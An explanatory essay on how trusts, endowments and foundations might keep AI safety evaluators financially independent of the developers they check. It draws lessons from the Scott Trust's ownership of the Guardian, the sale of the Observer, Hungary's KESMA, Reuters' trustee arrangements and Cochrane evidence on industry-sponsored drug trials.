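# Endowments and trusts as a way to keep AI safety oversight financially independent

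## Who oversees AI developers, who pays them, and how payment can bias findings

A handful of companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Many researchers and officials worry that such models could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, or could behave in ways their developers neither intended nor noticed. The developers test their own models for these dangers, and other people check how well they do it. An overseer is anyone whose job is to check a developer's safety, inside or outside the company. Overseers need money for salaries and computers, and much of it comes from the developers, their staff, or investors whose wealth depends on how well the developers do.

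Newspapers have a similar problem because they need money from owners and advertisers whom their reporters may have to criticise. Some papers responded by giving control of their shares or savings to people legally bound to protect the journalism. The Scott Trust, which owns the *Guardian*, is a well-known example. Whether AI overseers could adopt these arrangements depends on who holds the money, who can take it away, and what else the overseer needs from the company it checks.

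### The overseers and their money

A developer's own safety staff work closest to the models. They run tests and design safeguards, and the company they are checking pays them a salary and often shares. A board of directors, or in some companies a trust with the power to choose directors, sits above them and may be able to block a release or replace the chief executive. The company normally pays the directors and trustees too.

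Outside evaluators are organisations that test a developer's models or review its safety practices. Some are non-profits, such as METR, which runs on donations. Others are commercial firms, such as the consultancy Accenture, which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists alongside METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, reports that the field's money comes from a mixture of philanthropy and payments from developers. Single gifts can be very large for organisations of this size. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tests model ability, lists on its *Funders* page a $22.7 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026.

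Governments run their own evaluation institutes and pay for them from taxes. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues put the UK's AI Security Institute at more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and its American counterpart at substantially less. They estimated that METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and that the whole field of specialised safety evaluation had a few hundred full-time people.

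### A test for financial independence

Suppose an overseer finds something that the company would rather not hear. Can the company cut the overseer's income, and how soon? An overseer has financial independence if the company can neither lower its income nor raise it in response to what it finds. (Raising matters as well, since a bonus for good news works much like a fine for bad news.)

The answers differ a good deal from one kind of overseer to another.

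| Overseer | What the developer can do after an unwelcome finding | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | Dismiss them, or shrink their team's budget | Days or weeks |
| Directors, or trustees with power over the company | Depends on who appoints them; controlling shareholders can often replace directors | Often at the next election of directors |
| Commercial evaluator | Hire someone else next time | When the contract ends |
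| Non-profit evaluator with donated income | Nothing directly, though it can withdraw free use of its models | Model use: at once. Donations: when donors next decide |
| Government institute | Nothing directly, though it can lobby | The next public budget |

How soon an evaluator could lose its funding matters because few sources of income last forever. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) use a similar criterion in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, a study of twelve African evaluation projects. They treat an evaluator as holding its own resources if it controls them for the funded period and no provider can withdraw them at will. A philanthropic grant meets that condition, but free computing credits from a technology company meet it only in part. A three-year grant therefore lets an evaluator publish what it likes for three years, though deciding what to publish becomes harder in the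 months before renewal.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, rank the independence of auditors of AI systems on a scale from 0 to 3. Self-review scores 0, a second team that reports to the same managers scores 1, and a separate organisation paid by the audited company scores 2. An auditor scores 3 if somebody other than the company appoints and pays it and it has enforceable rights of access. They observe that most outside audits of algorithms today are at level 2.

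### Trusts, endowments and foundations

The arrangements that newspapers used rest on a few legal and financial ideas, which are easier to understand by following one sum of money. Suppose a donor has $10 million and wants it to pay for tests of AI models.

If the donor gave the money to an evaluator outright, the evaluator might spend it in two years and then have to ask for more, from the same donor or from someone with a greater stake in its findings.

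The donor could instead set up a trust, a legal arrangement in which people called trustees hold property for a stated purpose or for named beneficiaries. The trustees control the $10 million but may not treat it as their own. A document called the trust deed sets out the purpose, the trustees' powers and how the terms can be changed. If the deed lets the donor cancel the trust, the donor can respond to an unwelcome report by taking back whatever money is left. If the trust is irrevocable, the donor cannot take the money back but has no obligation to add more.

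An endowment is a fund that its holders invest so that the returns pay for an organisation's work over the long term. If the trustees invest the $10 million and spend 4% of it each year (the spending rate), the evaluator receives $400,000 in the first year and can expect roughly that much for decades if the investments do reasonably well. That pays for only a very small team, whereas the full $10 million could have paid for a serious team for two years.

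A foundation is an organisation, usually a charitable one, that holds money or shares and uses them for a purpose. In some countries a foundation is a legal person with a board and no owners, while in the United States the word covers charities set up as either trusts or corporations. If the donor's $10 million goes into a general grant-making foundation, its board can give $400,000 to the evaluator one year and to a malaria charity the next, so the evaluator's funding is not secure even though the foundation's is.

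A developer cannot withdraw the money in any of these cases, provided that the donor has no tie to the developer. Even an irrevocable trust can leave the evaluator financially dependent on the developer in two ways. The developer may be the donor, and the evaluator may be counting on a second gift. Or the $10 million may consist of shares in the developer, in which case a damaging report could shrink the endowment without any action by the company.

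### Four routes of pressure

A company's interests can influence an overseer through ownership, revenue, access and careers. Discussions of independence tend to focus only on ownership and revenue, partly because only those two appear in financial accounts.

Ownership can bias findings because an evaluator with shares in a developer loses money if its own report lowers the share price. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, asks that developers neither own nor govern the evaluators they rely on. Anthropic says evaluators should have no equity in the company they evaluate. But many people qualified to do this work own such shares, often because they used to work for a developer, and Brundage and colleagues fear that excluding all of them would leave too few qualified auditors. They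 would bar direct holdings for the person who leads an audit and require everyone else involved to disclose theirs. Former employees of an unlisted company may be unable to sell their shares at short notice, and an auditor with an index fund may own small stakes in several developers without having chosen to.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the social scientist Joe Bak-Coleman worries about indirect financial ties between AI companies and evaluators. Billionaires invest in the companies and also fund charities, those charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. Bak-Coleman asks how readers would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity stood between them and the inspectors. These grants, jobs and board seats do not establish that anyone softened a finding, and Bak-Coleman's argument does not depend on that. It concerns whether the public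 can be expected to trust the structure. METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, uses a similar test, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. An evaluator in this position passes a narrow reading of the independence test, since the developer cannot cut its grants. But a donor with a large stake in the developer might cut them, so the test has to cover donors as well.

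Because there are so few AI developers, an evaluator funded by their fees would struggle to avoid depending heavily on each one. Auditors in other industries often consider their independence threatened when one client supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An evaluator that charged only developers, in equal amounts, would need ten of them to keep each at 10%, or seven to keep each below 15%. There are barely that many companies at the leading edge. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that evaluators could take on other kinds of client. The Forum's letter also rules out other significant business between evaluator and developer, on the sensible ground that a firm with a large consulting contract has more to lose than its evaluation fee.

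An evaluator with ample funding can still be in a weak position because it needs access, meaning permission to use a model, read internal documents or interview staff. Developers take part in most evaluations voluntarily, negotiate the terms, and can decline next time. Even an evaluator that takes no fee may depend on developers for something it would otherwise have to buy. METR, for example, acknowledges on its website that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it model access and tokens (units of model use that customers ordinarily pay for), and it uses them for general research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

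Career interests can also bias findings. An evaluator's staff may have come from a developer and may hope to return, and developers pay extremely well. METR's founder, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as elizabethbarnes, wrote that fundraising limits METR's recruiting to some degree, "especially given the skyrocketing comp that AI companies are offering". Bak-Coleman gives the example of Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, later ran an AI programme at a philanthropic funder, and now heads the evaluator Guidelight. Such experience also makes people useful as evaluators. Finance usually handles this conflict with a cooling-off period between jobs, but in a field of a few hundred people, a long one could exclude much of the talent. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees might work on narrow technical parts of an audit without leading it.

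### How payment can bias findings without fraud

Payment can bias findings in these ways even when nobody is bribed and the evaluator is honest. The most obvious safeguard is a rule that pay must not depend on results, which both the Forum's letter and Brundage and colleagues endorse. Such a rule stops the crudest abuse, but at least three others remain possible.

The developer's choice of evaluator is probably the least appreciated way that payment can bias findings. If ten honest evaluators looked at the same evidence about a model and four of them would call the risk unacceptable, choosing one at random would produce a critical report four times in ten. A developer that knows all ten by reputation can hire from the other six every time and avoid a critical report, even though every evaluator is honest and no fee depends on the answer. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies' freedom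 to pick their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries.

The hope of repeat work can influence evaluators even after a company has hired them. A fixed fee for this year's audit does not remove this pressure, because an evaluator with staff to pay may still want next year's contract. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing can decay into "rubber stamping" when auditors compete for contracts from the firms they audit. They believe this happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis, and they add that the bias may be unconscious.

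Self-censorship is the hardest to detect, because it consists of questions that nobody asked or sentences that somebody toned down. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who championed two new state laws on AI auditors, told CalMatters that evaluators say they "have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in" (*‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure*, 2026, reprinted in Lost Coast Outpost). Her account is second-hand and the evaluators are anonymous, so it cannot show how common self-censorship is. Still, evaluators have little reason to invent an admission that makes their own reports look weaker. They feared losing access at least as much as money.

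### Evidence from drug trials

Medicine has far better data than AI safety does on what happens when a product's maker pays for the research on it. The standard reference is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, published by Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. The review includes 75 papers, each comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials in total.

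The results are risk ratios. A ratio of 1 means an outcome was equally common in both groups, and a ratio of 1.27 means it was 27% more common among industry-sponsored studies.

| Outcome, industry-sponsored against other studies | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers | Cochrane's grade for the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment appeared to work | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 | Moderate |
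| Favourable overall conclusion | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 | Low |
| Favourable result on harms | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 | Very low |
| Conclusion agreed with the study's own results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 | Not stated in the summary |

If 50 out of 100 independently sponsored studies reached a favourable conclusion, we would expect about 67 out of 100 studies sponsored by interested parties to do so. The figure for harms is close to useless because its interval runs from a large difference in one direction to a larger one in the other.

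The reviewers found that sponsored studies were no worse on most standard checks of method, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments and whether they kept track of them afterwards, and were better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). A reader who checked each trial against the usual list of flaws would therefore have missed whatever was producing the difference. According to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), the team suggested several possible causes: the framing of the question, the design and conduct of the study, the analysis, the selective reporting of good results, and "spin" in the conclusions.

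The Cochrane review cannot establish that sponsorship causes the difference, although Cochrane writes that it "leads to" more favourable results and the senior author, Lisa Bero, spoke of "definitive evidence" of bias. The review drew on comparisons of existing studies, in which sponsors had not been assigned to trials at random. Drug companies may pay for trials mainly when they already have good reason to think the drug works, while public funders take on the doubtful cases. This alone would give sponsored trials a better record.

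The last row of the table shows that results and conclusions agreed less often in company-funded studies than in other studies. This is harder to explain by companies simply backing better drugs, which should make both results and conclusions more favorable without making them agree less often. The difference looks like spin, though the estimate rests on six papers and its confidence interval nearly reaches 1.

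The ratios also cannot isolate the effect of paying an outsider, because the industry-sponsored studies include trials that the companies ran themselves. The review compares sponsors but does not test whether a different way of paying for trials would reduce bias. Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on whether a different way of paying AI auditors would make audits more accurate, so they declined to recommend a particular payment model. The drug trials give good reason to suspect that a developer's money will bias findings somewhat, and to doubt that checks on method alone will catch the bias, but they cannot be used to predict how large it will be.

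### How far the newspaper comparison goes

Newspapers and AI evaluators are valuable only if people believe what they publish, and both may take money from someone with an interest in the contents. A legal barrier between the payer and the writers can help in either case.

Newspapers and safety evaluators have quite different markets. A newspaper sells to thousands or millions of readers, and often to many advertisers, so it loses little revenue if one angry customer leaves. Hardly anyone buys a safety evaluation. Brundage and colleagues can imagine insurers, regulators and large corporate customers paying for them, but that would still be few buyers. Newspaper trusts have often protected a business that earned most of its own income, whereas an evaluator's endowment might have to cover nearly all of the evaluator's costs.

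A newspaper also doesn't need a company's permission to publish a story about it, because reporters can work from leaks, court files and former employees. Evaluators can do some work on models that any customer can use, but the more serious questions concern what happens inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing finished models shortly before release could not have caught some recent incidents, because the problems arose much earlier in development. Apollo, itself an evaluator, wants developers to admit embedded evaluators, who would have continuing access close to an employee's. Developers pledged in 2026 to admit some, but in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that the results at OpenAI fell short. For now, companies grant this access and can withdraw it, although California's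 governor has asked a group of experts whether the state should require it.

An evaluator that gains access to a developer may still not be free to publish what it finds. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help rival developers. METR could still publish its broad conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and state which findings depended on them, which is more than many contracts allow. But readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust, and even a large endowment would not have freed METR from the redaction terms.

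## Trust ownership: who holds the shares and who chooses the trustees

A developer that disliked an evaluator's reports could try to buy the evaluator if its owner were willing to sell. Newspaper owners have received such offers for well over a century. Trust ownership guards against such a purchase by giving the shares to trustees, who cannot keep the proceeds of a sale. The *Guardian* has had owners of this kind since 1936, long enough to show the arrangement's protections and limits.

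### How the Scott family gave the paper away

C. P. Scott, who edited the *Manchester Guardian* (now the *Guardian*) for 57 years, bought it with other family members in 1907. When he died in 1932, his sons John and Edward inherited the company. Edward died in a boating accident a few months later. Britain taxed inherited estates heavily, so if John died too, his heirs might have to sell the company to pay the tax. Victor Keegan, a *Guardian* journalist who sat on the trust from 1982 to 1993, describes how the family responded in a chapter of Levy and Picard's *Is There a Better Structure for News Providers?* (2011).

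On 10 June 1936 John Scott gave all the ordinary shares to seven trustees, all connected to the paper. He got nothing in return and went on drawing his salary of £2,000 a year. He could have become very rich by selling them, since the company also owned the highly profitable *Manchester Evening News* and press barons such as Lord Beaverbrook had money to spend. But he kept the right to appoint and dismiss the trustees, so for the trust's first twelve years the paper's independence depended on his good intentions about as much as it had before.

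In 1948 lawyers advised that, because the 1936 deed let the trust accumulate income, the trust would be exposed to tax if John Scott died while the deed was in force. To set up a new trust, the trustees first had to return the shares to private hands. They named five beneficiaries, four of them grandsons of C. P. Scott, and transferred the whole company to them. A solicitor told the five men that the shares were now their absolute property. They promptly settled the shares on a second Scott Trust, with themselves and three others as trustees. John Scott gave up his power over appointments, and from then on the trustees chose their own successors. He died five months later, and the tax authorities argued their claim for three years before dropping it.

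The most serious threat to the second trust came from one of its own members. In 1966 Laurence Scott, who chaired the newspaper company and was the dominant trustee, explored a merger with *The Times* without telling most of the other trustees. The editor, Alastair Hetherington, and the trustees' chairman, Richard Scott, stopped it. The trustees had the legal power to refuse a merger, but they knew so little about the business that they might not have learned of this one until it was nearly complete. They didn't get much better management information until a review in 1991 and 1992. They also ruled that the company's executives must always hold fewer than a third of the seats.

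### From trust to limited company

A non-charitable trust in England cannot last forever. The Scott Trust had to end by 2030, and Keegan writes that the trustees feared a tax bill of tens of millions of pounds when it did. In October 2008 they moved their shares in Guardian Media Group, which publishes the *Guardian*, into a new company called The Scott Trust Limited. According to the trustees' explanation, printed in *Guardian-owning Scott Trust to fold after 72 years* (Ponsford, 2008), the company may not pay dividends. Nobody can alter its core purpose, which is to secure the *Guardian*'s financial and editorial independence in perpetuity, and if the company ever closes, its assets must go to a body with a similar purpose.

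The Scott Trust is therefore now legally a company rather than a trust, and its constitution serves the purpose of a trust deed. The change made it more open, because a company has to publicly file its accounts and constitution. Shareholders can normally remove directors who do a bad job, but in 2008 the old trustees became both the new company's directors and its only shareholders, so no outsider could vote to remove them.

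The Scott Trust's *Strategic Report for the Year Ended 31 March 2025* (2025) describes the group's three main parts as they are now. The Scott Trust Limited is the parent, Guardian Media Group runs the journalism and the business around it, and The Scott Trust Endowment Limited manages the investments, worth about £1.3 billion at the end of 2024. Until recently the same managers ran both the newspaper and the investments, and Scott Trust Endowment (2025) describes the new subsidiary as a way to separate the two. The idea came from a governance review, completed by the Scott Trust in 2021, which recommended that the Trust think about long-term investment and stop meeting short-term funding needs.

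That review, together with a governance framework that took its present form in February 2024, divides the main powers as follows.

| Decision | Who takes it |
|---|---|
| Appointing the editor-in-chief | The Trust's board |
| Deciding what to publish | The editor-in-chief |
| Removing the editor-in-chief | The Trust's board, if it judges that the editor is not serving the Trust's purpose |
| Appointing the chair of Guardian Media Group | The Trust's board |
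| Appointing the chief executive | The board of Guardian Media Group |
| Annual budgets and three-year plans | The board of Guardian Media Group, with the Trust's approval |
| Selling a significant part of the *Guardian*, or merging it | At least 75% of the Trust's directors |
| Appointing new directors of the Trust | The Trust's existing directors |

Keegan considered the choice of editor the Trust's most important job, because an editor is almost impossible to sack. The *Guardian* had only three editors in the 55 years before he wrote. The Trust has rarely intervened in editorial matters, but it has sometimes overruled managers on commercial ones. It once made the *Manchester Evening News* stop carrying sex advertisements, at a cost of £1 million a year.

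The board chooses its own new directors. A nominations committee recommends candidates to the full board, and the Scott Trust's *Corporate governance* (2021) lists only existing directors as members of that committee. Directors normally serve five years and can serve five more. One is a member of the Scott family, and another is a serving *Guardian* journalist. The staff hold an advisory vote on who the journalist should be, but the journalist sits as an ordinary director and may not report back to colleagues. In 2024, having a journalist on the board proved to be of little use to the staff.

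### The sale of the *Observer*

The *Observer*, founded in 1791, is the world's oldest Sunday newspaper. Guardian Media Group bought it in 1993. By 2024 it had no website of its own, and its articles appeared on the *Guardian*'s website. That year Tortoise Media, a loss-making start-up run by James Harding, a former editor of *The Times*, offered to take it over.

In an open letter that September, the Trust's chairman, Ole Jacob Sunde, wrote that the Trust had helped the paper through hard times but was "not there to fill gaps in annual operating budgets" (Scott Trust, 2024). He added that managers had to be honest about parts of the business that would not contribute to future growth. The group had just reported a deficit of £36.5 million, according to the trade publication Press Gazette, although Sunde's letter said the deficit was expected and attributed it to planned investment in America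 and Europe. A British Sunday paper that existed only in print had little place in a plan to invest abroad, where the group already earned more than a third of its revenue, as Michigan Public (2024) reported.

In the year to August 2024, the *Observer*'s revenue was £16.4 million, £3 million more than its direct costs. But Guardian Media Group said the paper made a loss after including its share of common costs, such as offices and technology. Selling it would save money only if those common costs fell too. If the *Guardian* still needed the same building and systems, the sale would leave the group £3 million a year worse off, apart from whatever Tortoise paid.

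Journalists at both papers held two 48-hour strikes in December 2024, the company's first since 1971, and asked the Trust to pause so that other bidders could come forward. Near the end of the first strike, with about 500 journalists out, the Trust's board met at nine in the evening and approved the deal in principle. The National Union of Journalists called the timing "particularly shabby". Sunde told staff in an email, reproduced in full in Ponsford's *Scott Trust approves sale of The Observer to Tortoise Media*, that no credible rival had emerged. Two anonymous approaches had come through lawyers without any detail, and the businessman Dale Vince was interested only if the Tortoise deal ran into trouble. This answer is fair but incomplete, because a seller already negotiating with one buyer shouldn't expect many others to do serious work on a bid.

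The two sides signed later that month, on terms reported in Tobitt (2024), *Tortoise-Observer deal signed and Lucy Rock named print editor*. Tortoise paid in cash and shares and did not disclose the amount of cash. The Trust put £5 million into Tortoise and received 9% of the merged company, which valued the company at about £55 million. Other investors, including a charitable foundation set up by the Labour donor Gary Lubner, put in another £20 million. Tortoise also agreed to buy printing, distribution and marketing services from Guardian Media Group for five years, and Tobitt reports that the group would eventually receive more than the £5 million it had put in.

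The media analyst Alex DeGroote thought the Trust had paid too much for its stake. He valued each business at one year's revenue, which made Tortoise worth about £6 million and the *Observer* about £16 million. The total of £22 million is well short of £55 million, though the higher figure could include the £25 million of new investment. Even so, the Trust gave up the larger and better-known business and received less than a tenth of the combined business.

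The Trust did get Tortoise to promise to keep printing the paper on Sundays, create at least a dozen reporting jobs, nearly double the editorial budget and honour the Trust's liberal values in its editorial code. The Trust would also have a seat on the company's board and another on a separate editorial board. Staff who moved would keep their pay and conditions and could apply for internal vacancies at the *Guardian* for 18 months, while those who did not want to move could take enhanced redundancy. Press Gazette reported that freelance contributors would get contracts on their existing terms until the end of March 2026. Most of these protections ran out within a year or two. The permanent ones were the stake and the two board seats, which let the Trust object but, on the terms announced, gave it no veto over job cuts or a further sale.

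### The *Observer* under its new owner

Tortoise published its first edition on 27 April 2025, without many of the people who had produced the previous one. Estimates of how many left vary. *What happens when five seasoned journalists embrace the creator economy?*, on the trade site journalism.co.uk, says that around 60% of the journalists took redundancy. Press Gazette had earlier reported that more than half of the staff left, while Tobitt, in *Observer growth ‘on plan’ says co-CEO nine months after Tortoise takeover*, gives a figure of at least a third of 70 editorial staff. No sport, business or international reporters moved to Tortoise.

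Carole Cadwalladr, who had written for the paper for 20 years and had criticised the sale, was one of the freelance contributors who expected to transfer. Tortoise ended her contract before the takeover, and the union expressed "serious concern" that this followed her criticism, according to *Carole Cadwalladr dropped by Tortoise ahead of Observer takeover*. The timing doesn't prove that Tortoise dropped her because of her criticism, but a general promise of editorial independence was not much use to a contributor whose new employer could decline to renew her contract.

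The paper itself has had mixed results. In September 2025, Brooker reported in *Observer cuts casual shifts amidst drop in pages for Sunday title* that it had fewer pages, although August papers are usually thin. One source said casual production shifts on Saturdays had dropped from twelve to three. Tobitt found that by December the *Observer* was printed on better paper and had a higher cover price and a subscription website. An investigation into the bestselling memoir *The Salt Path* had lifted its monthly UK audience from 1.6 million in June to 2.6 million in July, but by November it was back to 1.7 million. Richard Furness, the co-chief executive, said the business was "completely on plan". The print editor appointed at the time of the deal had left by then.

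Three months later, the company offered redundancy terms to all 140 of its employees and warned of compulsory cuts if too few accepted, according to HR Grapevine's *The Observer offers voluntary redundancy to all staff amid digital pivot* (2026). This was less than a year after a takeover that came with a promise of new jobs. Some of the journalists who left had founded their own title, *The Nerve*, which had 5,000 paying subscribers by the end of its first year, as Tobitt (2026) reports in *The Nerve reaches 5,000 paying subscribers in first year*.

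### Did the Trust do its job?

The Trust's defenders can cite its constitution, whose core purpose mentions only one newspaper, the *Guardian*. A secondary purpose, promoting press freedom and liberal journalism more widely, applies only as far as it is consistent with the first. Directors who depleted the endowment to keep publishing a declining Sunday paper might well have been neglecting their duty. Although others opposed the buyer, Tortoise, the former *Observer* editor Roger Alton called it the "ideal owner" in Press Gazette.

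The sums involved weaken this defence. A paper with revenue of £16.4 million, which covered its direct costs, did not threaten the survival of an owner with £1.3 billion. The Trust could have afforded to keep it for many years. Its directors thought they had better uses for the money and for managers' attention, and they may have been right, but that makes the sale a business judgement rather than something the *Guardian* needed to survive.

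Alan Rusbridger, who sat on the Trust during his twenty years as editor of the *Guardian*, argued against the sale in *Prospect*. The Trust's founding instruction is that the paper should carry on "in the same spirit as heretofore". Rusbridger takes this to cover how the paper treats its journalists as well as its politics, and he argues that the journalists had no meaningful say in the sale. He seems to be right on that narrower point. The Trust consulted them, but they had no vote, and their one colleague on the board was not there to represent them. The board was able to approve the deal during a strike.

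The staff did have some influence. A public campaign in 2009 had made Guardian Media Group drop a plan to close the *Observer* and turn it into a magazine, and the union's threat of further strikes in 2024 won assurances for freelance contributors. But the staff had no right they could enforce when persuasion failed. Staying with the Trust would not have guaranteed their jobs either. The group made hundreds of people redundant after the 2008 financial crisis, some of them compulsorily, while the Trust was its sole owner.

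The two readings are compatible. The Trust's directors acted within their purpose, and that purpose protected only what it named. If an evaluator's founders wrote a deed telling trustees to preserve "the evaluator", the trustees could close a programme that infuriated the developers, keep the organisation in business, and say with some justice that they had done what the deed required. It would be safer for the deed to name the work, such as testing the most capable models for dangerous abilities and publishing the results. However, a very precise description would soon be out of date in a field that changes as fast as AI, and "the same spirit as heretofore" has lasted since 1936 partly because it is so vague.

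### KESMA: the same form with different trustees

Sunde described the Scott Trust's ownership of the *Guardian* as "a structural guarantee of independence" in the Trust's *A stabilising force in a fractured world* (January 2026). Hungary offers a good reason to doubt that the structure alone can guarantee independence.

In November 2018 the owners of most of Hungary's pro-government private media gave their companies to a new foundation, the Central European Press and Media Foundation (KESMA). It took in more than 400 outlets, including news sites, radio stations, a television channel and regional daily newspapers. As with the Scott Trust, the owners asked for no payment, and the foundation was supposed to serve a public purpose and had no shareholders who could draw a profit. Viktor Orbán's government declared the merger a matter of national strategic importance, which exempted it from review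 by the competition authority.

On paper, KESMA closely resembles the trust set up in Manchester in 1936 to own the *Guardian*, but its first board came from circles close to the ruling party, Fidesz, and included one of the party's members of parliament. Its outlets also relied heavily on state advertising. Nobody needed to take over the foundation, because its founders had chosen a sympathetic board at the start. The ownership structure that protects the *Guardian* from a hostile buyer also protected KESMA's outlets from any buyer who might have wanted to make them more critical of the government.

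Whoever first controls a foundation is hard to remove. This is excellent if the first board is independent. If it isn't, a foundation is worse than ordinary ownership, because shares in a company can at least change hands. An AI developer, or investors with large stakes in one, could set up and endow a body called an independent safety foundation, make the gift irrevocable, and appoint friendly trustees who choose friendly successors. That body would meet a narrow test of financial independence, but its reports might still be worth very little.

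### What research finds about ownership and journalism

One newspaper and one foundation cannot show what a form of ownership usually does. Comparative research is limited, and much of it consists of case studies. When Levy and Picard compiled their collection, Levy remarked on how little detailed information existed about alternative owners. People with long careers inside the organisations wrote several of its chapters. Keegan writes candidly about the 1966 affair, but he also admits to "tingles of pride" at what the *Guardian* was achieving. The collection also covers trusts that survived, so it cannot show how many failed.

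In *How Media Ownership Matters* (2025), Rodney Benson, Mattias Hessérus, Timothy Neff and Julie Sedel compare news organisations in the United States, Sweden and France under four kinds of owner: companies listed on a stock market, privately held companies, civil-society owners such as foundations and other non-profits, and the public. They use interviews with news executives and editors, along with industry data they collected, to assess how well each kind of owner supports critical and inclusive public debate. No kind of owner does best in every respect, and non-profit and public owners have weaknesses as well as strengths. The content of the news also depends on an outlet's funding and target audience.

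The effect of ownership is hard to isolate because newspapers don't get their owners at random. A foundation-owned paper may also have richer readers, an endowment, or a founder with strong views, and any of these could explain why it publishes more investigations than a publicly traded one. The drug trials in the Cochrane review had the same problem. Civil-society owners are also a broad category, so a finding about non-profit owners in general may not apply to a trust whose board chooses its own new members.

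I expect the evidence to transfer to AI evaluators only in its most general form, which is Levy's point that a charitable news organisation without enough money is unlikely to produce more good journalism than a commercial one in the same position.

### What a trust could do for an AI evaluator

Trust ownership matters most for evaluators that are companies with shareholders. Their founders and investors may want to sell, and the most obvious buyers include developers, cloud-computing firms that have invested in developers, and consultancies that want developers as clients. If trustees held the shares under a deed that barred sales to anyone with such an interest, a developer could not get control of the evaluator by offering a high price. The deed could also copy the Scott Trust's rule that a sale needs approval from three-quarters of the board. A non-profit such as METR already has this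 protection because it has no shares to sell, but it still matters who picks its board.

But a trust can hold only shares, and most of an evaluator's value is in its staff, who can leave. When the Scott Trust sold the *Observer*'s name, a large part of the newsroom declined to go with it. A developer could leave the trust alone and hire the evaluator's ten best people. The trustees would still own a company with a good reputation, but many of its staff would be gone.

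Trust ownership also brings in no money. The *Guardian* had support from other businesses. John Scott's gift included the *Manchester Evening News*, whose profits supported the *Guardian* for many years. Later the group had a stake in the car-sales business Auto Trader, which grew to be worth more than £1 billion. Keegan admits that things would look very different without that investment, which nobody expected to do so well. An AI evaluator has no sister business to support it.

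The *Maidenhead Advertiser*, a small English weekly, is an example of trust ownership without such luck. Lawrence Baylis gave it to a charitable trust in 1962 to keep it from larger newspaper groups, and none has acquired it since. But the paper supports the trust financially, as Neil Fowler recounts in Levy and Picard's collection, because its profits go to local good causes. When the *Advertiser* lost £284,000 in 2008–09, on turnover of £4.5 million, the trustees looked for further savings. An evaluator owned this way would be safe from takeover but would still have to raise money for next year's salaries, quite possibly from a developer.

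An evaluator could probably copy the *Guardian*'s division of powers more easily than its wealth. Its trustees could appoint the head of testing, dismiss the head for serious misconduct and approve the budget, but have no right to see a report before publication. The 1966 affair suggests two additions. Trustees should receive regular information about negotiations with developers, including any talk of a merger or a large contract, and only a minority of them should be managers of the evaluator. Even then, trustees could use the budget to exert influence, for example by cutting staff from the team behind a report they can't edit.

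### Choosing the trustees

All of this depends on the trustees being independent themselves, and newspapers have tried several ways of choosing them.

| Who chooses the trustees | Example | Main risk for an AI evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| The founder or donor | Scott Trust, 1936 to 1948 | A donor with money in a developer stays in control |
| The sitting trustees | Scott Trust since 1948 | Trustees pick people like themselves, and nobody outside can correct them |
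| The staff | Advisory vote for one seat on the Scott Trust | Staff may want jobs at developers later, or protect their own programmes |
| A committee drawn from several bodies | Reuters | The bodies may have ties to developers too |
| A government or its allies | KESMA | A government that wants its AI industry to win may choose lenient trustees |

Letting the founder choose the first trustees is hard to avoid, since somebody has to name them. The power becomes dangerous if it continues. John Scott never seems to have abused his, but a donor who can dismiss trustees has nearly as much control over an irrevocable gift as over a revocable one. A donor could name the first board and then give up the power after a fixed period, say three years.

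Boards that choose their own successors are good at keeping outsiders away, which is what the Scott family wanted in 1948. They suit an organisation with a strong and widely shared tradition. An AI evaluator would probably have no such tradition, and it would recruit from a small field in which, as Bak-Coleman complains, the same people move among developers, funders and evaluators. A board that started with two or three members close to the industry could easily become closer to it without anyone intending that. Renewable terms add a little to the pressure to conform, because a trustee who makes trouble needs colleagues' support to get a second term.

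The news agency Reuters has the most elaborate arrangement of the newspaper-era trusts. Its trustees use powers that come from a special share to protect principles of independence and freedom from bias. As of 2011, according to Leonard Berkowitz in Levy and Picard's collection, a thirteen-member committee nominated candidates for trustee. It consisted of five existing trustees, four representatives of press associations, two judges of the European Court of Human Rights and two representatives of the company, by then Thomson Reuters. There had to be at least fourteen trustees, and none could be a Reuters employee. Neither the company nor the sitting trustees had enough seats on the committee to choose new trustees on their own.

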